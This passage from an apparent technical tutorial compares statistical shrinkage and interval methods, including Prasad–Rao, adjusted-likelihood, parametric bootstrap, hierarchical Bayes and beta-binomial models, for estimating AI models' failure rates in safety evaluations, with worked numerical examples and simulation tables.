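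The factor also raises nonzero estimates of A, from 6.25 to 10.5 for the original ten models. Lahiri and Li (2009), in *Generalized Maximum Likelihood Method in Linear Mixed Models*, report a larger relative increase in the 1993 state poverty data, from 0.43 to 2.42. They argue that overestimating A is partly a benefit, because the shrinkage factor is convex in A and standard methods therefore tend to shrink too much. The MSE formula needs the same bias term as before, B² times the bias of Â. The bias is now positive, so the term lowers the MSE estimate, which is 3.58 for the ten models. Hirose and Lahiri warn that some bias corrections can produce a negative MSE estimate.

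Other factors serve other purposes. Hirose and Lahiri multiply the REML likelihood by A + D_i, along with a weak second factor that keeps the estimate positive. This makes the estimated B nearly unbiased. Since g1 is D(1 − B), the plugged-in g1 is then nearly unbiased too, and the MSE formula needs only one g3:

estimated MSE = g1 + g2 + g3

California's estimated MSE in 1992 falls to 1.72, below the state's sampling variance. When the variances are equal, the method gives almost exactly the same estimate of B as Efron and Morris's, which was 0.293 for the ten models. Model 10's estimated rate is 13.9%, with an interval of 10.2% to 17.6%.

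Hirose and Lahiri tested their formula in a simulation based on the 15 states with the noisiest estimates. For the three states they tabulate, g1 + g2 was 10% to 18% too low on average. The Prasad–Rao formula with REML was 2% to 10% too high, and Hirose and Lahiri's formula was within 5% of the true value.

A positive Â does not guarantee a good interval. *A new adjusted maximum likelihood method for the Fay–Herriot small area model* (Yoshimori and Lahiri, 2014) is the source of the weak second factor. Used alone with REML on the data set with rates from 7% to 13%, this factor gives an Â of only 0.3 and a plug-in half-width of 1.1 points.

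### A factor chosen for coverage

In their paper on confidence intervals, Yoshimori and Lahiri choose the factor for its effect on coverage. They keep the plug-in formula, EBLUP ± 1.96√g1, and look for an estimate of A that makes it work. Multiplying the REML likelihood by a factor h(A) shifts Â and adds a new term to the expansion for coverage. They set this term equal and opposite to the 1/m error and solve for h. For equal sampling variances the solution is

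h(A) = A^((1 + z²)/4) × (A + D)^((7 − z²)/4 + mq/2)

where q is the group's leverage (1/m when the groups share a common mean). The remaining coverage error is of order m^(−3/2). The interval is also always shorter than the direct one, because g1 = AD/(A + D) is less than D for any finite A. None of the corrections above that reach this order can promise that.

For the ten models, the powers are 1.21 and 1.29, and the estimate of A is 25.6, more than three times the REML value. The shrinkage factor falls from 0.377 to 0.150. Model 10's estimated rate is 14.7%, with an interval of 10.8% to 18.5% and a half-width of 3.8 percentage points. In the data set where Â was zero, the half-width is 3.3 points.

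An A of 25.6 is not a sensible estimate of how much the models differ, because it is larger than the total variance of the observed rates, 11.9. It also depends on the confidence level through z. The method gives 24.8 for a 90% interval, 25.6 for 95% and 27.4 for 99%. When sampling variances or leverages differ, each group gets its own estimate of a variance they are all supposed to share. Yoshimori and Lahiri accept this and recommend the estimate only for building intervals. An evaluator who follows them would publish a best estimate of about 13.4% for Model 10 beside an interval centered on 14.7%, and would have to explain why the two differ.

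The method also needs enough groups. The factor grows with A, so with too little data the product keeps rising and has no maximum. With p regression coefficients, including the intercept, the condition is

m > (4 + p)/(1 − q)

With a common mean, this requires at least seven models. Unusual covariates raise that minimum. In a regression on size, for example, one very large model with a leverage of 0.64 would raise it to 17.

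Hirose relaxes the condition by using only the first part of the factor, A^((1 + z²)/4), which is the same for every group. The variance in the interval is then g1 + g2 + (7 − z²)/4 × g3, and four models are enough at the 95% level. If this interval is longer than the direct one, Hirose uses another adjusted interval instead, which needs at least six models but is always shorter. For the ten models, A is 14.0 and Model 10's interval is 14.2 ± 3.8.

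### Choosing among the formulas

The table compares the methods for ten models with a common mean. All the methods treat the sampling variances as known. Every method except the direct interval also assumes that the true rates are normally distributed.

| Interval | Further conditions | Order of coverage error | Length compared with direct | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | None | Same | 11.3% to 19.7% |
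| Plug-in | Â above zero | 1/m | Always shorter | 10.1% to 16.7% |
| Prasad–Rao with 1.96 | Similar sampling variances | 1/m | Shorter with more than 5 groups | 9.7% to 17.2% |
| Prasad–Rao with t, 9 degrees of freedom | Similar sampling variances | 1/m | Shorter if B is above 0.5 | 9.1% to 17.8% |
| 1.96 with calibrated variance | Â well above zero | m^(−3/2) | No upper limit | 9.6% to 17.3% |
| Yoshimori–Lahiri | At least 7 groups | m^(−3/2) | Always shorter | 10.8% to 18.5% |
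| Hirose | At least 4 groups, or 6 for the substitute | m^(−3/2) | Always shorter | 10.4% to 17.9% |

Every interval includes 15%, so the company can't tell from any of them whether Model 10's true rate breaks its rule. The adjusted-likelihood intervals exclude the 10% average, mainly because they shrink Model 10 less, but the other corrected intervals include it, so whether the model appears worse than average depends on the method. An evaluator should therefore choose a method before seeing the results and give little weight to a finding that depends on the choice.

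The order of the error says little about its size with ten or fifteen groups. Hirose's simulation with 15 groups and equal sampling variances is more informative. These results are for groups with ordinary covariates:

| Interval | Coverage, B = 0.5 | Length | Coverage, B = 0.9 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 82.8% | 2.4 | 66.1% | 1.2 |
| Prasad–Rao with 1.96 | 94.1% | 3.1 | 99.5% | 2.6 |
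| Diao calibration | 98.1% | 6.3 | 99.9% | 18.0 |
| Yoshimori–Lahiri | 95.9% | 3.3 | 97.7% | 2.9 |
| Hirose | 96.2% | 3.2 | 98.8% | 2.9 |
| Direct | 94.9% | 3.9 | 94.7% | 3.9 |

The Prasad–Rao interval does at least as well here as the newer methods, despite its larger theoretical error. It is the shortest of the intervals with coverage close to 95% or above, and its variance formula is easy to explain. When every model answers the same number of prompts, an evaluator has little reason to use anything more complicated.

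When test counts are unequal, an adjusted-likelihood interval such as Hirose's is a better choice than the Prasad–Rao interval. This applies when an evaluator adds a model with 20 prompts to a table of models with 200, or breaks failure rates down by language. In the design where the Prasad–Rao interval covered a noisy group only 86.8% of the time, Hirose's interval covered it 98.9% of the time and was still about half as long as the direct interval.

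## Corrections by bootstrap and by full Bayesian fitting

Statisticians derived the formulas above by hand, for large numbers of groups, and had to rework many of them for each way of estimating A. An evaluator with a computer can avoid most of that algebra by simulating her evaluation many times and recording how far the shrunken rates are from the simulated true rates, or by treating A as uncertain and averaging over its plausible values.

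### The parametric bootstrap

A bootstrap measures the error of an estimate by repeating the analysis on artificial data. In the parametric version, the artificial data come from the fitted model. Chatterjee and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Estimate μ and A from the observed rates.
2. Draw a true rate for each model from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance, then draw an observed rate around it with variance D_i.
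3. Estimate μ and A again from these artificial observed rates, by the same method, and compute the shrunken rates.
4. For the model of interest, take the artificial true rate minus its shrunken rate, and divide by √g1, calculated from the new estimate of A.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more, and find the values q1 and q2 that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.
6. Return to the real data. The interval runs from EBLUP + q1√g1 to EBLUP + q2√g1.

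The plug-in interval is the special case where q1 is −1.96 and q2 is 1.96. The simulation reproduces the real analysis's errors in estimating the pooled mean, A and the interval's width, so q1 and q2 account for errors in all three.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the coverage error is of order d³n^(−3/2), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of estimated parameters. When d is fixed, the better formulas in the last section have errors of the same order. With a common mean, there are two parameters to estimate, μ and A, so the expression equals 0.25 for ten models and 0.09 for twenty. The actual coverage errors also depend on an unknown constant multiplier, but these figures suggest that the theorem gives little assurance of accurate coverage with ten models.

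The method's main advantage is that it is general, so the evaluator doesn't need a new formula for each case. The proof covers statistical models with several random effects, such as AI models crossed with suites, and any weighted sum of effects, such as the difference between two AI models' true rates.

### Simulated variances of zero

Step 4 divides by √g1, which is zero whenever the new estimate of A is zero. The theorem therefore assumes a positive estimate. If the real data give an estimate of zero, the method can't start, because every artificial model would have the same true rate. *Parametric Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model* gives an example with data on family incomes in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. The authors fitted the ordinary model separately to each year from 1981 to 1988. The estimate of A was zero in three of those years,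 so they couldn't compute an interval for them.

The bootstrap interval can be infinitely wide even when the estimate of A from the real data is positive. For the ten invented models, A is 7.44, but REML gives an estimate of zero in 5.3% of the artificial data sets, which makes the standardized error infinite. Because that is more than 5%, no finite multiplier covers 95% of the errors, and the interval for Model 10 is infinitely wide. With twenty models and the same variances, only 0.7% of the artificial estimates would be zero, and the multiplier would be about 2.3.

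One solution is to estimate A with a method that can't return zero, such as Li and Lahiri's adjusted likelihood. This gives an estimate of 10.5, a multiplier of about 2.1 and an interval of 10.2% to 17.5% for Model 10. Another solution is to divide by the Prasad–Rao standard error, which is always positive. In the last section's direct calculation, the interval based on that standard error had about 95% coverage with the usual multiplier of 1.96, so the bootstrap would return nearly the same multiplier and leave Model 10's interval at 9.7% to 17.2%. The bootstrap therefore helps the evaluator very little when every model answers the same number of prompts.

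### The 2008 simulations

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the bootstrap on 15 groups with unequal sampling variances and a true A of 1. They ran 10,000 simulations, with 1,000 bootstrap samples in each. The table gives coverage, with average length in parentheses. The last column is the length of the direct interval.

| Sampling variance | Plug-in | Prasad–Rao | Bootstrap | Direct length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
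| 4.0 | 83.1% (3.12) | 92.4% (3.82) | 96.1% (4.50) | 7.84 |
| 0.6 | 85.4% (2.14) | 98.0% (3.19) | 96.2% (2.83) | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 85.8% (2.02) | 98.0% (3.08) | 96.0% (2.65) | 2.77 |
| 0.4 | 86.1% (1.89) | 98.2% (2.93) | 96.1% (2.43) | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 89.7% (1.12) | 97.3% (1.87) | 95.7% (1.28) | 1.24 |

(The paper gives the last variance as 0.2, which must be a misprint. Even with μ and A known, no interval with 95% coverage could average less than 1.60 in length at that variance. A variance of 0.1 fits the reported lengths.)

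The bootstrap interval covered the true value close to 96% of the time in every group. The Prasad–Rao interval was too short for the noisiest groups and longer than the direct interval for all the others. But the comparison somewhat favors the bootstrap, which used Fay and Herriot's estimate of A, while the plug-in and Prasad–Rao intervals used a cruder moment estimate. The same paper tests an interval that allows a fairer comparison, because it combines Fay and Herriot's estimate with a corrected variance and the usual 1.96. That interval covered the true value 90.4% of the time in the noisiest groups and 93.7% to 95.2% of the time in the rest, so the bootstrap's advantage over it is mostly in the noisiest groups. Chatterjee and colleagues don't say what they did when the estimate of A was zero.

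The paper's second set of simulations, which doubles every variance, is suspect and deserves no weight. Doubling the variances should make every interval 1.41 times as long, but in the table, the Prasad–Rao interval for the second-noisiest groups shrinks from 3.19 to 2.93, and its coverage falls from 98.0% to 87.3%. With 10,000 runs, chance could explain a change in coverage of only a fraction of a percentage point.

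In *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, Sen, Hirose and Lahiri also doubled every variance in a simulation with 15 groups, using two adjusted-likelihood intervals. The intervals became about 1.4 times as long, and their coverage changed by at most 0.4 points. So the 2008 paper's remark that larger variances make the traditional intervals perform even worse probably results from an error in that paper's simulation.

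### Resampling the observed results

The more familiar bootstrap draws new data sets from the observed results. Applied to the ten observed rates, it would produce data with no known true rates to compare the shrunken estimates with. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this bootstrap generally doesn't converge to the right distribution for a shrunken estimate, however many groups there are.

The bootstrap can work for an average over a suite if the evaluator resamples everything that would vary in a new evaluation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tests this for agents that operate a computer, using a simulation with success rates calibrated to real evaluations and several runs of each task configuration. Intervals from resampling only the runs contained the true suite-level score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%,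 which is still poor.

### Averaging over the between-group variance

The parametric bootstrap simulates data with A fixed at 7.44, but the ten observed rates give a 95% confidence interval for A of 1.2 to 35. A full Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty. The evaluator chooses a prior distribution for μ and A, describing her beliefs before seeing the results. She combines it with the data using Bayes' rule to get a posterior distribution, then averages each model's rate over the values of A, weighted by their posterior probability. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes, as opposed to empirical Bayes.

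The law of total variance shows how the averaging widens the interval. The posterior variance of a true rate is

average of (variance of θ_i given A) + variance of (mean of θ_i given A)

With a flat prior on μ and equal sampling variances, the mean of θ_i given A is the familiar shrunken rate, ȳ + (1 − B)(y_i − ȳ). Its variance is g1 + g2, which simplifies to

D × [1 − (m − 1)B/m]

Both expressions are linear in B, so the evaluator needs only the posterior mean and variance of B. The first term becomes the same expression with B replaced by its mean. The second becomes the variance of B times (y_i − ȳ)², which is the term in Morris and Tang's formula.

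Now add a flat prior on A, which treats every positive value as equally likely. The posterior density of A is then proportional to the function that REML maximizes. Rewriting it in terms of B = D/(A + D) gives a density proportional to

B^((m−5)/2) × exp(−SB/(2D)), for B between 0 and 1

where S is again the sum of squared deviations. Apart from the cutoff at 1, this is a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a known mean and variance:

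mean of B = (m − 3)D/S

variance of B = 2 × (mean of B)²/(m − 3)

The mean is Efron and Morris's estimate, which they reached by a different argument. Putting both results into the law of total variance gives the formula that Carl Morris published in 1983:

variance = D × [1 − (m − 1)B̂/m] + (2B̂²/(m − 3)) × (y_i − ȳ)²

For the ten models, B̂ is 0.293 with variance 0.0245. Model 10 is 5.5 points from the mean, so its variance is 3.31 + 0.74 = 4.06, and its interval is 13.9 ± 3.9, or 9.9% to 17.8%. Model 5 is half a point from the mean, so the second term is almost zero and the half-width is 3.6 points. The plug-in interval has a half-width of 3.3 points for both models.

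The method also works for the data set in which the observed rates ran from 7% to 13% and the estimate of A was zero. The cutoff at B = 1 matters there, so the evaluator has to average over the exact density. The mean of B is 0.63, and the model with 26 failures gets a rate of 11.1% ± 3.0. The evaluator doesn't need a special rule for this case because the method never fixes A at a single value.

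### How much the prior matters

With ten groups, the data leave A uncertain enough that the prior still matters. The table gives Model 10's estimated rate, plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations, and the probability that its true rate exceeds the company's 15% limit. Every row uses the same data.

| Prior | Mean of B | Model 10 | Chance above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to A/(A + D) | 0.26 | 14.1 ± 3.9 | 32% |
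| Flat on A | 0.29 | 13.9 ± 3.9 | 29% |
| Flat on √A | 0.37 | 13.5 ± 4.0 | 23% |
| Half-normal on √A, scale 4.5 points | 0.40 | 13.3 ± 3.9 | 20% |
| Half-normal on √A, scale 0.9 points | 0.73 | 11.5 ± 3.1 | 2% |

The half-normal is the right half of a normal curve centered at zero, so it favors small differences between models. Its scale sets how quickly larger differences become implausible. The first four priors give similar results. The last prior makes Model 10 look comfortably safe, mainly because the evaluator assumed from the start that the models hardly differ.

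The two half-normal scales come from worked examples by Luettgau and colleagues, who give the standard deviation between AI models, measured in log-odds, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in one case and 0.5 in another. Near a failure rate of 10%, these correspond to about 0.9 and 4.5 percentage points. Anyone who copied the prior with a scale of 0.1 into a safety evaluation would get the last row of the table. They recommend simulating from the prior before using it, which should catch this mistake.

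The choice of prior matters more with fewer groups. If only four models had been tested and their observed rates had the same variance, a flat prior on A would move a model's estimate from 15.5% to 14.8%, while a flat prior on √A would move it to 13.9%. With three models, a flat prior on A doesn't give a valid posterior, because too much probability lies at arbitrarily large values of A.

Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, face the same problem in clinical trials, where a variable such as region may divide the patients into only two to five subgroups, too few to estimate precisely how much a drug's effect varies. They use a half-normal prior on the standard deviation and recommend choosing the prior's scale based on the differences between subgroups that it implies. For a scale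 φ, the absolute difference between two subgroups has a median of 0.52φ and lies between 0.02φ and 3.09φ with 90% probability. Scales based on the effect the trial was designed to detect performed well in their simulations.

An evaluator could use the same figures to choose a scale. A scale of 4.5 points implies that two models' true failure rates typically differ by about 2 points and occasionally by 14, which seems reasonable for general-purpose chatbots. A scale of 0.9 implies that a gap of 3 points would be surprising, and she should assume this only if earlier evaluations had shown it. She should choose the scale before seeing the results, since Model 10's developer would have an obvious preference about which one she used.

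With ten to thirty subgroups, Wolbers and colleagues can also fit all the subgrouping variables together, using a horseshoe prior that shrinks most effects almost to zero but shrinks a few large ones very little. These joint models tended to have smaller errors and depended less on the prior's settings, but had slightly more bias and worse coverage. Every shrinkage method in the study had a lower mean squared error than separate subgroup estimates.

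### Longer intervals and calibrated ones

Bayesian averaging usually produces a longer interval than the plug-in method, but the extra length doesn't necessarily make the coverage more accurate. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, Bradley Carlin and Alan Gelfand raised this objection in the early 1990s against a method that imitates hierarchical Bayes. Carlin and Gelfand gave an example in which lengthening the interval increased its coverage error.

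For the ten models, a Bayesian interval can instead have coverage above its 95% target. If A is really 7.44, the same kind of calculation as for the plug-in interval gives Morris's interval about 95% coverage. But if all ten models share one true rate, coverage is about 99%. The Bayesian 95% is an average over the prior, so coverage at a particular value of A can differ from it. Basu, Ghosh and Mukerjee later showed that the coverage error of Morris's interval is still of order 1/m, as it is for the plug-in interval, although Morris's error is far smaller for these ten models.

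Carlin and Gelfand calibrated the interval by parametric bootstrap, adjusting it until it contained the simulated true rates 95% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues agree that this can work well, but warn that repeating the calibration makes intervals more variable and helps less each time. They prefer to start with an accurate interval, and their own bootstrap takes no more computing than one round of calibration.

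Sen and colleagues start with adjusted-likelihood intervals that have the right coverage to within an error of order m^(−3/2), and look for a prior that also gives those intervals a 95% posterior probability, on average over data sets. When all the sampling variances are equal, this prior is proportional to A/(A + D), as in the first row of the table. It gives Model 10 a rate of 14.1% ± 3.9. The two adjusted-likelihood intervals that the paper matches are 14.7% ± 3.8 (Yoshimori and Lahiri's) and 14.5% ± 3.8 (Hirose's, in a different version from the one in the last section).

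A flat prior on A doesn't quite match. It gives these intervals a probability of 95.8% for the ten models, according to the expansion in the paper. To the same order of approximation, the Bayesian 95% interval from the flat prior is therefore a little too short. The difference is too small to matter here, but it grows with (D/A)², so it would be about eleven times as large with 60 prompts per model.

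When test counts differ, the matching prior becomes proportional to

A × (A + D_i) × Σ 1/(A + D_j)²

which includes the model's own sampling variance, D_i. So the evaluator would need one prior for a model with 20 prompts and a different one for a model with 200, although both priors describe the same A. This is hard to defend as a statement of belief. It's better understood as a device for showing that the two kinds of interval can agree.

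The simulations support the result, though the intervals do somewhat worse when the data are noisy. With 15 groups and sampling variances between 0.3 and 0.7 times A, the average posterior probability of the intervals was 94.1% to 94.9%. When the sampling variance was twice A, it fell to between 93.0% and 93.9%. An evaluator who wants a Bayesian interval with good coverage can therefore often use an adjusted-likelihood formula instead of the simulation that Bayesian software usually needs.

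### HiBayES

Simulation is hard to avoid in a model with several levels because no simple formula can fit it. HiBayES, the software that Luettgau and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute, draws thousands of values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method in which each draw depends on the one before. By default it runs four separate chains, and the user checks that they agree. The institute describes three worked examples.

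The first model estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, treating the two domains as draws from one population. Estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues say that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than these intervals and may mislead readers. But direct intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the unshrunk estimates, are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, practically identical to the Bayesian ones. Shrinkage has almost no effect here because each domain has more than a thousand questions.

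The choice of target makes more difference. A plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model gives each domain similar weight, so its overall estimate falls midway between the two domains, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

The second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. The conventional tests and the hierarchical model agree about where the two models differ. On DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, the intervals are 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, they are 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%.

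Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Evaluators shouldn't adopt this rule, since an interval can be wide simply because the evaluator ran few tests. A model tested on five prompts would have an interval wide enough to contain those of many other models, and would count as equivalent to all of them. To show that two models are equivalent, the evaluator needs the interval for the difference between their rates to lie within a margin she considers unimportant.

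The third example uses agents and has far less data per task. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, about ten times per setting, giving 11,650 results in total. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution predicted the data better than a plain binomial model. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

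None of the three examples tests the coverage of the intervals.

### Bayesian models against simpler bootstraps

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. The "naive" confidence interval treats all results as independent, the item-level bootstrap resamples individual items, and the cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups of related items. As in the HiBayES paper, the first two test cases use question-answering benchmarks and the third uses an agentic benchmark. In the third case, the researchers also varied the amount of data to see how much each method's answers changed.

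The methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they don't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agentic benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

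Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but a prior automatically adds some stability. A prior fixed at no effect would give perfectly stable estimates that were wrong whenever reasoning helped. The fourfold figure therefore doesn't show that the hierarchical intervals have better coverage. To show that, the researchers would have to draw small samples from a very large set of results and count how often each type of interval contains the full-data rate, as Kawano and colleagues did for the Fay–Herriot model.

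In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. They first group prompts with similar meanings, since a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. This reduced the mean absolute error by between 4% and 73%. Because the range is so wide, an evaluator can't assume a large gain on her own suite.

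The Bayesian interval also depends on the assumed noise within each group. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. Allowing for the extra variation markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (tasks that require tools). If an evaluator uses the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n in such a case, D is too small, and averaging over A won't correct it.

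## Rare failures and uncertain sampling variances

All the corrections so far treat the sampling variance, D, as known. This assumption does little harm with 200 prompts and failure rates near 10%. But developers train models hardest against the most dangerous requests, so an evaluator who tests those may see only a handful of failures, or none. The formula p(1 − p)/n then estimates D poorly.

Suppose ten models each answer 200 prompts from a more dangerous suite and fail 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 times. The mean rate is 2%. For the model with no failures, the formula gives a sampling variance of zero. The shrinkage factor D/(A + D) is then also zero, so the model's estimate stays at the observed rate of 0% and its interval has no width. Yet a model with a true rate of 1.5% would have no failures on 200 prompts about 5% of the time.

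The formula also distorts the other models' estimates. It gives a variance of 0.25 for one failure and 2.4 for ten, so models with few failures get more weight in the pooled mean, which drops from 2.0% to 1.6% (with A at 1.7, as estimated below). The model with ten failures has the largest variance, so its estimate moves 58% of the way to that mean, from 5% to 3.0%. With the same D for every model, it would move only to 3.9%. The method therefore shrinks the worst model's estimate too much and doesn't shrink the estimates for models with no failures at all.

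### Bounds for a clean result

A model with no failures in n prompts still has a sensible direct interval. Its upper end is the failure rate p at which n safe answers in a row would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to eight published safety suites. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight suites. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol, reports zero events in 20 trials as an upper limit of 13.9% on the event rate, which passes because the protocol had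 set a tolerance of 20% in advance.

For two-sided intervals, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate. For zero failures in 200, it runs from 0% to 1.9%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both methods had close to nominal coverage even with very few questions, while the normal interval and the ordinary bootstrap had coverage that was too low.

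The normal interval's coverage was as high as 92.5% with 100 questions in those simulations because few of the true rates were close to zero. At a true rate of 1.5% with 200 prompts, its binomial coverage is only 80%, because it misses the true rate whenever the model fails once or not at all. The Wilson interval's coverage in the same case is 97%.

### A variance borrowed from the other models

These direct intervals use no information from the other nine models. The simplest way to bring shrinkage back is to calculate D for every model from the pooled rate, which gives 0.02 × 0.98/200, or 0.98 in squared percentage points. The observed rates have a variance of 2.67, so A is 1.69 and B is 0.37. The estimated rate for the model with no failures is then 0.7%.

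Survey statisticians often fit a generalized variance function, which predicts each group's variance from its expected rate or other characteristics. A safety evaluator could do this by taking each model's predicted rate from the regression on model size and using it as p in p(1 − p)/n.

Recalculating the variance from the shrunken rate of 0.7%, which seems a better guess for that model than 2%, gives a D of 0.36 and a new rate of 0.35%. Repeating the step takes the rate back to zero.

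Even with a good D, the normal model's interval has the wrong shape. The plug-in interval for the AI model with no failures is 0.7 ± 1.5, so it includes negative rates. The Prasad–Rao correction widens it to ± 1.75, which extends it further below zero.

### Changing the scale

Another approach is to transform the observed rates, shrink them on the new scale, and convert the results back. For the arcsine transformation, the evaluator works with arcsin(√y_i). The slope of this function at p is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). Squaring the slope and multiplying by p(1 − p)/n gives

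sampling variance ≈ 1/(4n)

The formula for D no longer contains the unknown p, so the evaluator knows D in advance, at least approximately. To convert a value back to a rate, she takes its sine and squares the result.

The evaluator can convert the ends of an interval in the same way without changing its coverage. The function always increases, so the original interval contains the transformed rate exactly when the converted interval contains the rate itself. The lower end can be negative on the arcsine scale, and squaring would turn it into a positive rate, so she has to set negative ends to zero before converting them.

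Averages on the arcsine scale don't convert exactly to average rates, and the variance formula is inaccurate for very small counts. For the model with no failures, the plain arcsine method estimates a rate of 0.1%, with an interval that ends at 0.9%, even though 200 safe answers can't rule out a rate of 1.5%. In 1948 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed adding 3/8 to the number of failures and 3/4 to the number of tests before transforming. This raises the estimate to 0.6% and the upper end of the interval to 1.7%.

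The logit transformation takes the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It doesn't exist for zero failures, so analysts commonly add half a failure and half a safe answer to each model's results. The sampling variance is then about

1/(failures + 0.5) + 1/(safe answers + 0.5)

The model with no failures has a sampling variance of 2.0, compared with an estimated between-model variance A of 0.27, so its estimate moves 88% of the way to the pooled mean and its rate becomes 1.8%. A model with one failure has a sampling variance of 0.67, so its estimate moves less and its rate becomes 1.7%. The method therefore ranks a model that failed once as safer than one that never failed, so evaluators shouldn't use it when failures are rare.

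Transforming the data also does not solve the problem of estimated variance components. *Adaptively Transformed Mixed Model Prediction of General Finite Population Parameters* (2017) used simulations with 30 areas to compare plug-in intervals from a transformed model with bootstrap-calibrated intervals. The plug-in intervals were shorter, but their coverage was below the nominal level in every area. The calibrated intervals were more accurate.

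### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model avoids the normal approximation altogether. Each model's number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ and a strength K, and it acts like K earlier tests in which μK failures occurred. After y failures in n tests, the estimated rate is

(y + μK)/(n + K)

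This is a shrinkage estimate with B = K/(n + K). The uniform prior is the special case with K = 2 and a mean of 50%.

With a mean of 2% and K = 100, the prior counts as two failures in 100 tests, and the model with no failures in 200 tests has an estimated rate of 2/300, or 0.67%. With K = 500, the prior counts as ten failures in 500 tests, and the estimate is 10/700, or 1.43%. If the company had a limit of 1% for this kind of harm, the same test results would give a 20% probability that the model exceeds it in the first case and 83% in the second.

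So nearly everything depends on K, which the evaluator has to estimate from ten models. The variance of the number of failures is

nμ(1 − μ) × (n + K)/(1 + K)

The observed variance is 10.7, and binomial noise alone would give 3.9. Solving for K gives about 115. But with the mean held at 2%, the 95% likelihood interval for K runs from about 30 to nearly 1,000. The estimated rate for the model with no failures is 0.3% at the low end of that interval and 1.7% at the high end.

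Treating K = 115 as exact repeats the plug-in mistake. For the model with no failures, putting a uniform prior on B and averaging over its possible values raises the standard deviation of the true rate from 0.48 to 0.59 points, even without counting error in the mean. The table compares the results for that model. All rows except the last treat the estimated variance or strength as exact.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
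|---|---|---|
| Normal, own variance | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Normal, pooled variance | 0.7% | −0.8% to 2.3% |
| Arcsine | 0.1% | 0% to 0.9% |
| Arcsine with Anscombe's correction | 0.6% | 0.05% to 1.7% |
| Logit with half a failure added | 1.8% | 0.7% to 4.5% |
| Beta-binomial, K = 115 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Beta-binomial, averaged over K | 0.9% | 0.05% to 2.2% |

The averaged interval is wider than the Wilson interval, which uses no data from other models. Pooling raises the estimate above zero, but with ten models it doesn't lower the upper limit.

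### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model can include covariates and several random effects, which are awkward to add to the beta-binomial model. It sets the log-odds of model i's true rate equal to μ + u_i, where u_i is normal, and treats the number of failures as binomial. NIST's toolbox and HiBayES use mixed models of this general kind. Zero failures cause no trouble because the analyst never transforms an observed rate. With 200 trials, they contribute the factor (1 − p)^200 to the likelihood, where p is the true rate. This factor is 1 at a rate of zero, 0.13 at 1% and 0.02 at 2%.

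Jiang and Lahiri (2001), in *Empirical best prediction for small area inference with binary data*, derived the counterpart of the EBLUP for this model. The best predictor is the average true rate given the observed count, and the empirical version uses estimated parameters. They also derived an approximation to the empirical predictor's mean squared error. The error of this approximation shrinks faster than 1/m, the same accuracy as the Prasad–Rao formula in the normal model.

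James Booth and James Hobert had proposed a different measure in 1998. In the normal model with equal test counts, g1 is the same for every model, whatever its results. In a logistic model, the uncertainty about a rate depends on the count itself, so an average over all possible counts describes neither the model with no failures nor the one with ten. Booth and Hobert therefore calculated the error given the group's own data. Ning, Hui and Welsh (2025), in *Inferential procedures for random effects in generalized linear mixed models*, set out its parts, which match those of the normal case:

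- The variance of the random effect if the parameters were known, which corresponds to g1.
- The variance added by estimating the parameters, which corresponds to g2 + g3.
- A bootstrap correction for calculating the first part from estimated parameters, which does the job of the second g3.

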